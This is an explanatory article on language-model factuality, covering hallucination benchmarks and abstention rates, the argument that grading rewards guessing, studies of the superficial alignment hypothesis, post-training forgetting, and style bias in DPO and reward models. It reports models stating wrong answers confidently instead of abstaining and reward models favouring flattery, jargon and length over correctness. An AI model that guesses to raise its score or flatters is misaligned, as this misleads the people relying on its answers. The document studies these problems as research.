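Gemini 3 Pro led the first FACTS ranking, in December 2025, with an average of 68.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 followed with 62.1% and 61.8%, though their strengths differed. GPT-5 scored 77.7% on Search against 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was ahead on the other three parts. Gemini 3 Pro, despite ranking first overall, scored 69.0% on Grounding, five points below its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the FACTS Score is an average, it might not change if alignment training made a model recall less but stay closer to its documents.

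The average combines only each part's accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a model abstains. Cheng and colleagues report abstentions separately. The table shows Parametric results for six models, in percent. "Wrong" is the percentage left after subtracting right answers and abstentions, so it may include a few answers that the judge couldn't classify.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those attempted | Right minus wrong |
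|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 77.6 | 54.2 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 39.8 | 31.3 | 42.2 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | 49.6 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 69.9 | 14.4 | 18.4 | −54.2 |

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are a real example of the difference between models A and B. GPT-5 has slightly lower accuracy, but o3 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast differ much more. Their Parametric scores, which count toward the average, are almost the same, yet Grok 4 Fast gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

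### Error rates of 2026 models

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on two parts of FACTS in March 2026, with 85.6% on Search and 78.9% on Parametric. Both scores are about two points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

More recent comparisons come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) also publishes the hallucination rate defined above, the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the blog arrowtsx.dev, listed the rates of several models in June 2026, ranging from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rate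 was 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 86% for GPT-5.5.

In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misreads this as the share of all factual questions on which the model hallucinates. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. If the model got 45% right, it would have answered about 2% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 53%. By the same formula, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% on FACTS Parametric, although only 22% of its answers were wrong.

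Laboratories' own figures are harder to compare. Aigazine reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both rates can describe the same performance because a response usually makes many claims. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, had done worse than the original GPT-5 Thinking on both measures.

OpenAI's August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant in the company's measurements, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026). OpenAI had also tuned the model to give shorter, more direct answers, so some of the drop may come from length alone. The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a single test, on cases that users had flagged. None of these OpenAI figures comes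 with an abstention rate, so readers can't tell how much of any improvement comes from answering less often.

Language models still make errors on easy questions. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. A single run would miss some of these failures, because a model that is usually right will often be right on that run.

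### Does grading reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the scoring rules help explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after alignment training. Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and developers tune the model to do well on popular benchmarks, most of which count only right answers. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

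The mathematics of the incentive is simple. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should answer if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, if } p>t$$

Ordinary accuracy corresponds to $t=0$, where errors carry no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". At $t=0.5$ an error loses one point, as in the AA-Omniscience index, and guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. At $t=0.75$ an error loses three points (the paper gives two, which doesn't fit its formula). Model A would then score −100 and model B −12, both below the 0 they would get by abstaining on every question.

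Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used an AI judge with a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. The researchers doubt that special hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose instead that the main benchmarks state in their instructions the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. A well-behaved model would then answer less often as the threshold rises, and testers could check this by comparing its error rates across thresholds.

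Other papers accept that the incentive exists but treat it as only part of the explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, whatever the grading rule. It also points to training on human feedback, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from benchmarks to reward models. If the reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, training pushes the model towards detailed fabrications. In that case, changing the benchmarks would not remove the incentive created by the reward model.

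Developers might keep a model guessing for commercial reasons even if every benchmark penalized guessing. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. It is uncertain whether they would, since they may also lose patience with a model that misleads them.

Kalai and colleagues show what a model that maximizes its test score should do, but they didn't compare models trained under different grading rules. On AA-Omniscience, models from developers who compete on much the same public tests had hallucination rates from 28% to 94%. This suggests that benchmarks leave developers a good deal of freedom in how often their models abstain.

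The proposal also fits short questions better than long answers. The paper acknowledges that "right, wrong or I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, minor errors and answers that omit a doubtful detail. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under ordinary grading, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search fails.

The FACTS Leaderboard appeared three months after the paper. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy, and they publish abstention rates for the Parametric and Search parts, but they still rank models by accuracy.

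## LIMA and the claim that alignment teaches only format

Preference training barely changed Tülu 2's MMLU score, but a model might still learn facts in the earlier stage, SFT. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that it learns very few. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment training then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model can already write a helpful answer, among many other kinds of text, and training makes it choose that kind. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

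Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the answers uniform. They used only Stack Exchange answers that had a score of at least 10, were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long and were not written in the first person.

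Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as the other model's in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the request, including 25 that were excellent.

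Experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model suggested that the quality of training examples mattered more than their number. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grade. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point.

None of these results shows whether LIMA's answers were true, because the study reported almost no tests with known answers. In one of its sample dialogues, LIMA correctly wrote that Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon, but when the user asked for a more vivid account, it described Buzz Aldrin stepping out first and Armstrong following a few moments later.

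The experiment does support part of the hypothesis. The training set contained about 750,000 tokens, far too few to cover the subjects LIMA could discuss, so most of its knowledge must have come from pretraining. But showing that 1,000 examples produce a likeable assistant doesn't establish what further training could add or destroy.

### Which words alignment changes

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of alignment training token by token. They collected aligned models' answers to 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. On average, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

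In three pairs of base and aligned 7-billion-parameter models, only 5% to 7% of the aligned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly stylistic words such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals, such as "cannot". The differences were largest at the beginning of an answer. In one example, where the answer was the Chihuahua, the base model already ranked the breed's name and the details of its size first.

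If alignment mostly changes style, a good prompt might achieve the same change without further training. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, places a general instruction and three carefully styled sample answers before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. AI judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while the developer's SFT version averaged 4.44.

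The token counts are a poor guide to accuracy, however, because a factual error can be as small as one digit, such as dating the Suez Canal's opening to 1859 instead of 1869. The base model also had the aligned model's text as context, and a well-chosen opening may have steered it towards the right fact.

URIAL's factuality scores are ratings by GPT-4, not checks against reference answers. Llama 2 7B scored 3.56 with plain examples in its prompt and 4.16 with URIAL, even though it had the same weights and therefore the same stored knowledge. URIAL's prompt may have drawn out more correct facts, or GPT-4 may have found the polished answers more believable.

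Lin and colleagues also found signs that fine-tuning can do harm. With URIAL, Mistral 7B correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, whereas the SFT version denied that the name had changed. The researchers also cited an earlier study in which SFT on one dataset cut the MMLU score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama from 42.5 to 30.3.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA and its successors relied on win rates for open-ended prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and scored them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

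$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ is 4, using ten times as many examples multiplies the score by $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8. The curve must eventually flatten, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the score kept rising with more examples over the range tested.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in the models' wrong answers on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors continued to fall. A reader who skimmed the answers after 100 examples could easily have missed that more training would still improve the reasoning.

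A direct comparison shows that win rates can be misleading. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. They measured the accuracy of both models and used LIMA's judging prompt to ask GPT-4o which model's answers were better.

| Test | Accuracy with LIMA's data | Accuracy with task data | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
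|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other, apparently because that model's answers read like a chatbot's. On the multi-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model, so a win rate is not always misleading. But LIMA's results cannot show whether the preferred answers to its 300 prompts were also the more accurate ones.

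The hypothesis covers facts as well as skills such as mathematics. To test whether fine-tuning can add facts, the researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on them. They then asked questions that required knowledge of one of the events and a further reasoning step, such as naming the father of the most-streamed artist on Spotify in 2023. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy from 12% to 37%, and raised the accuracy of a version already trained to answer multi-step questions from 27% to 55%. SFT can therefore add facts that a model can use, although training on unfamiliar facts can also encourage hallucination, as a later section explains.

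The same experiment shows that a score can rise without new facts. Before the researchers trained either model on the events, the base model correctly answered 8% of the direct questions about them, and the version trained on multi-step questions answered 32%. That training contained nothing about the events, so the second model must have been better at using the little relevant information it had, or at guessing.

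### How much of alignment is superficial?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to put a number on the superficial part. They started from the base version of Llama 2 and kept every layer fixed except the last, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this layer to imitate the probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's aligned version:

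$$\hat{l}=(W_b+\Delta W_b)\,f_b(x)$$

Here $f_b(x)$ is the base model's internal state after it has read the text $x$, $W_b$ is its original last layer, and $\hat{l}$ is the resulting scores. Training adjusts only $\Delta W_b$, the change to that layer, so the model still processes the text as before. Chen and colleagues therefore count whatever the new layer can reproduce as superficial. The table compares this method with LIMA's data and URIAL. TruthfulQA scores are for answers that are both true and informative.

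| Version of Llama 2 | Mathematics, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | Mathematics, 13B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 6.6% | 23% |
| With URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 17.7% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 42% | 11.4% | 51% |
| With a new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 22.6% | 55% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 32.4% | 71% |

On average, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. In the smaller model, it recovered nearly all of the TruthfulQA gain. As with the preference datasets, a model could become more truthful without gaining much new knowledge.

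One problem about the cost of pastries illustrates the new layer's limits. The base model added up the prices per dozen, ignored the quantities and answered $203. With the new layer, it laid out the calculation properly and found the right subtotals, but added them incorrectly and answered $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total, $694. These two totals differ by only one digit, which would hardly affect a count of changed tokens.

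*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) compared the internal layers of base and aligned models. It found that aligned models store facts in the same places as their base models, although training adapts some representations of those facts and creates new ones. The direction in a model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones was so similar before and after training that the researchers could use the base model's direction to steer the aligned model. The corresponding direction for refusing requests changed much more. These findings suggest that alignment preserves much of how a model represents facts internally, but they don't show whether the model will state a particular fact when a user asks for it.

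### A definition based on program length

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

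$T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the weights of a pretrained model. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights. Its length includes the compressed size of any prompt, training examples or additional weights it needs. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program require only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

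For some tasks the programs are very short. Before adaptation, the base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in a school mathematics test. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones did not improve it substantially.

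This helps reconcile LIMA with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A little information can produce a good score even if the best possible score requires far more. The original hypothesis didn't include a target score, so its supporters and critics could both cite real results.

Later training also makes good performance easier to reach. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After all the later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. However, that training included data for the same mathematics test, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

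Nobody can compute the true shortest program, so the study gives only upper bounds on its length. The main experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of which directly tests factual recall. The new definition also concerns how much information it takes to reach an ability, whereas Zhou and colleagues made a claim about where the ability came from.

### Gains and losses behind an unchanged average

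Most of these studies compare average scores, and an average can hold steady while a model loses some facts and gains others. The gains don't help someone who needs one of the lost facts. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models question by question. It tests nearly 30 pairs, each a model before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions.

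They define forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, as the share that go from wrong to right. Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because a lucky guess before training may become an unlucky one afterwards. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks at random from $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there will be one right guess on average, so a model with accuracy $a$ owes $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of it to luck. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share by the error rate after training to estimate the forgetting due to chance, and subtract the result:

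$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

The correction for backward transfer has the same size.

Take a test of 100 questions with four options each, on which a model scores 70 both before and after training.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 58 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 18 |

The average has not changed, yet 12 questions went from right to wrong and 12 went the other way. The estimate for chance is $(0.30/3)\times 0.30$, or 3%. Corrected forgetting and corrected backward transfer are therefore both 9%. (The formula also shows a slip in the paper's own example. When accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, the corrected figure is 8%, not about 6%.)

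Llama 3.1 8B changed in a very similar way when Meta turned it into an assistant. The estimated share of questions that the model really knew rose only from 54.5% to 55.1%. This small net change combined corrected forgetting of 10.8% (questions it knew before but not after) with corrected backward transfer of 11.4% (questions it knew only after).

The correction probably removes too little. In the example, a score of 70 implies that the model knew 60 answers and guessed the other 40. If it knew the same 60 after training and guessed again on the rest, about 7.5 questions would go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 3, because it uses the error rate for the whole test (30%) instead of the rate for pure guesses (75%). A model whose knowledge had not changed could appear to have forgotten 4.5% of the answers.

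Real models' guesses seem more consistent than this. INTELLECT-2, which is the reasoning model QwQ-32B with some further reinforcement learning, showed only 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Harmon and colleagues also ran every test at least three times and tried a stricter measure that counts only questions on which two runs agree. The two measures were highly correlated, so comparisons between models and subjects are more reliable than the exact percentages.

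### Where the losses and gains cluster

The researchers sorted the tests into subject groups. They call forgetting or backward transfer low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. The table shows results for two base models, each with an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model trained from it. Each cell lists corrected forgetting, then corrected backward transfer, both in percent.

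| Subject group | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | R1 Distill Llama 8B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 29.0 / 2.8 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.7 / 2.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 11.7 / 10.8 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 13.2 / 9.0 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 / 9.8 | 9.4 / 10.3 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 3.1 / 6.3 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 / 15.1 | 6.4 / 19.3 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 2.2 / 13.8 |
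| Logic | 10.9 / 17.0 | 4.8 / 28.9 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 2.8 / 11.8 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 / 19.3 | 3.3 / 35.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| Mathematics, written answer | 1.6 / 11.8 | 0.6 / 49.2 | 3.9 / 18.6 | 1.1 / 54.8 |
| All groups | 10.8 / 11.4 | 9.3 / 15.4 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 5.4 / 10.3 |

The losses are mostly in culture and knowledge, and the gains are mostly in mathematics and logic. Reasoning training produced larger gains than ordinary assistant training without much more forgetting. Larger models generally forgot less, but forgetting in the knowledge group did not change steadily with size. In the Qwen2.5 assistants, it rose from 6.8% at 3 billion parameters to 23.4% at 14 billion, then fell to 15.3% at 32 billion.

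The group labels can mislead. "Culture" consists of just two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" contains four tests, including one on counting objects and one on reading short stories. The many factual subjects of MMLU, from world history to anatomy, are mostly in the liberal arts group and the science and technology group, where all four models in the table forgot less than 10%. The two worst rows therefore don't show that alignment training erases a quarter of what a model knows.

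The content of the training data mattered more than the training method. Harmon and colleagues found little difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in the reasoning models, but models trained on a narrow range of tasks forgot more. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, showed 28.8% forgetting and 4.2% backward transfer. Light training caused little forgetting. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on LIMO ("less is more for reasoning"), a small set of mathematics problems, showed only 2.6% forgetting. Its backward transfer was 32.6% on mathematics with written answers and 6.2% overall.

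Averaging a model's weights from before and after training, as earlier researchers had recommended, did not reliably reduce forgetting. It helped slightly when training had changed the weights by about 2%. When training had changed them by 20%, the averaged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

### Lost knowledge or harder recall?

A wrong answer after training does not prove that the model has lost the fact. Harmon and colleagues point out that their forgetting measure may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has, and that backward transfer often reflects better recall of old knowledge. Their tests include examples of both.

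When the answer options were numbers, some models trained for coding gave the number instead of the letter of the right option. Others put the answer inside Python code. When the researchers tested coding models with a plain chat prompt, forgetting seemed large, but much of it disappeared when they added a few solved examples to show the expected format. They also had another language model extract the final answers, which reduced the most extreme results but did not change the overall pattern.

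The gains are just as hard to interpret. The researchers showed the base models a few solved examples, but gave the assistants only instructions and told them to think step by step. On MMLU, the base models answered without written reasoning. Most of the multiple-choice mathematics questions come from MMLU, so some of the gain on those questions may come from the assistants' chance to work through the problem.

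That cannot be the whole explanation, because the LIMO model also improved at mathematics, and it started from an assistant that had received the same instructions. But better reasoning does not show that the model learned new facts.

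## What a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers

Preference training changes style more readily than knowledge, partly because the answers in many training pairs differ in style but not in factual accuracy. Suppose a rater compares "In November 1869" with "Great question! The Suez Canal opened in November 1869" and prefers the longer answer. Both dates are right, so the choice gives no information about when the canal opened. DPO still raises the probability of the longer answer and lowers that of the shorter one.

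In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) measured how often this happened when they taught models new facts. They continued pretraining on text about the facts, then applied DPO. The preferred answer in each pair was a reference answer built from the source text, and the rejected one was the model's own reply to the same question. They aimed to suppress the model's errors, but by this stage the model had learned many of the facts and most of its replies were right.

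An AI judge found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about 265 articles. The share was 85% on AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club. In one QuALITY pair, both answers give the right option for how a character reacts to the Chrysler Building and differ only in wording and length (76 words for the preferred answer, 116 for the rejected one).

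These shares apply to answers that a model wrote about material it had just studied. Ordinary preference data usually pairs answers from different models or people, and its shares could be very different. The shares in this study also varied between models. Google's small Gemma 4 E2B had learned less from the continued pretraining, and 73% of its rejected answers on AToKE were wrong.

### Splitting the signal into fact and style

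DPO tries to widen the margin between the two answers in a pair, the difference between their values of $g_\theta$ (the rise in an answer's log-probability since training began). Yamamoto and Kawahara treat the margin of pair $i$ as a sum of two parts:

$$\Delta_i=g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\;\approx\;\Delta_i^{(F)}+\Delta^{(S)}$$

$\Delta_i^{(F)}$ comes from the factual difference between the answers and $\Delta^{(S)}$ from the stylistic difference. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so DPO gives every pair the same weight, whether the rejected answer is false or just wordier.

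All five pairs in their illustration differ in style, and two also differ in factual accuracy. Ordinary DPO moves the model one unit towards the preferred style for each pair and one unit towards the correct facts for each of the two factual pairs, so the model moves five units in style and two in fact in total.

Style-debiased DPO swaps the labels on the style-only pairs, so that training now raises the model's own correct answer. It also gives these pairs a weight $w$ that makes the stylistic pushes cancel. If a share $p$ of the $N$ pairs has a factual difference, the condition is

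$$Np-w\,N(1-p)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the illustration, $p$ is 2/5 and $w$ is 2/3.

| | From the two factual pairs | From the three style-only pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, style | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ordinary DPO, fact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Style-debiased DPO, style | 2 | 3 × (−2/3) = −2 | 0 |
| Style-debiased DPO, fact | 2 | 0 | 2 |

By the same arithmetic, ordinary DPO would move the model about three units in style for every unit in factual accuracy on QuALITY, and nearly seven on AToKE. Even without the style-only pairs, the two factual pairs would still move the model two units in style.

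The cancellation depends on assumptions that hold only roughly. One is that the stylistic difference is the same in every pair. This is plausible here because the reference answers follow a template and one model wrote all the rejected answers, but the rejected answers vary widely in length. The judge also classifies answers with minor factual errors as style-only cases. The proof covers only the average update at the very start of training, and if wrong answers tend to have a distinct style, the model can still learn to associate that style with wrong answers.

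### What reversing the pairs achieved

The table shows accuracy on AToKE for three models after continued pretraining alone and after each kind of DPO.

| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Continued pretraining only | Then ordinary DPO | Then style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

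Ordinary DPO did the most damage to Qwen3, whose rejected answers were most often correct, and almost none to Gemma 4. The mechanism predicts this order, though three models are a small sample and Llama lost much less than Qwen3 despite a similar share of wrong answers. The mechanism also fits the rise in Olmo 3's PopQA scores during DPO, where many of the rejected answers came from a much weaker model.

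The gains on QuALITY are less certain. Continued pretraining brought Llama 3 8B to 56.2%. Ordinary DPO peaked at 52.8% with the learning rate from the original DPO paper and at 56.5% with a quarter of that rate. Style-debiased DPO reached 59.2%, but three runs averaged 58.6% at their best checkpoints and only 56.8% at the end of training. Discarding the style-only pairs gave peaks between 55.3% and 56.8%, and a method that corrects only for length reached 57.3%.

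Style-debiased DPO also changed style. On QuALITY, the average answer grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint, whereas ordinary DPO had shortened it to 15. The longer answers usually included a summary of part of the story before the chosen option, so some of the accuracy gain may come from reasoning in writing. That can't explain the 23-point rise in accuracy for Gemma 4 on AToKE, where answers averaged 10 words both before and after training.

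### How far preference training can move a model

If ordinary DPO pushes down correct answers, it might also erase the knowledge behind them. Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage. After the penalty, the ideal assistant $\pi^*$ must still do at least as well as the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which incurs no penalty. This gives

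$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the increase in average reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a gain of one point, the divergence can be at most 10. A further inequality relates the divergence to $S$, the share of facts the model has stored:

$$|S(\theta)-S(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})|\;\le\;L\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

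The constant $L$ describes how strongly stored knowledge depends on the model's output probabilities, and the study doesn't measure it. If $L$ were 1, a divergence of 10 would allow a change of up to 2.2, but $S$ cannot change by more than 1. The formula therefore supports the idea that a small move preserves knowledge but gives no usable limit. The first bound also applies only to the ideal assistant, and actual training can overshoot it. With the higher learning rate, both kinds of DPO finished about six points below their best QuALITY scores.

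The average score across six general benchmarks fell by only 0.8 points during style-debiased DPO, compared with 6.3 points during continued pretraining on the QuALITY material. Half of the DPO data consisted of general preference pairs meant to prevent forgetting, so the smaller drop can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Reward models and the RM-Bench test

A reward model also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If both answers are equally correct, it can fit the rater's choice only by scoring something other than correctness, and length is an easy candidate. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data learned a strong link between length and reward from this mild imbalance.

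*RM-Bench* (2024) tests how a reward model judges answers when style favors the incorrect one. Each item has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

| Style of the correct answer | Against a short wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a formatted wrong answer |
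|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that judged only content would do about equally well at all three levels, while one that relied on length or formatting would do well on Easy and badly on Hard. Random choice scores 50%. The items cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, so "correct" sometimes means refusing a harmful request rather than stating a fact.

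The benchmark's 2024 tests covered nearly 40 reward models. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward scored 69.5% overall. Skywork-Reward, another leading model, scored 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Many reward models still have this weakness. Wang and colleagues trained one from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork collection, a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. It scored 87.6% on the Easy setting of *RM-Bench*, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five other reward models in *BiasReducer* and found Hard scores from 44.6% to 60.0%. THU-KEG, the research group behind *RM-Bench*, later posted a much higher Hard score of 80.2% on the project page for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict.

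Simple rewording can also mislead a reward model. *reWordBench* (2025) altered test items in ways that should not affect which answer is better, and the accuracy of some leading reward models fell well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one group of questions.

### Features that reward models like more than people do

RM-Bench checks reward models against correct answers, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares them with human judgments on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, then rewrote them again without that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

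Reward models moderately favoured answers with more of the feature being tested (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly disfavoured them (−0.12). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

The four reward models were all trained on the Skywork collection, so the researchers looked there for the source of their preferences. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, the preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People also favoured lists in those pairs, so the increase is not all error. The models' preferences differed from people's much more for jargon and vagueness than for lists.

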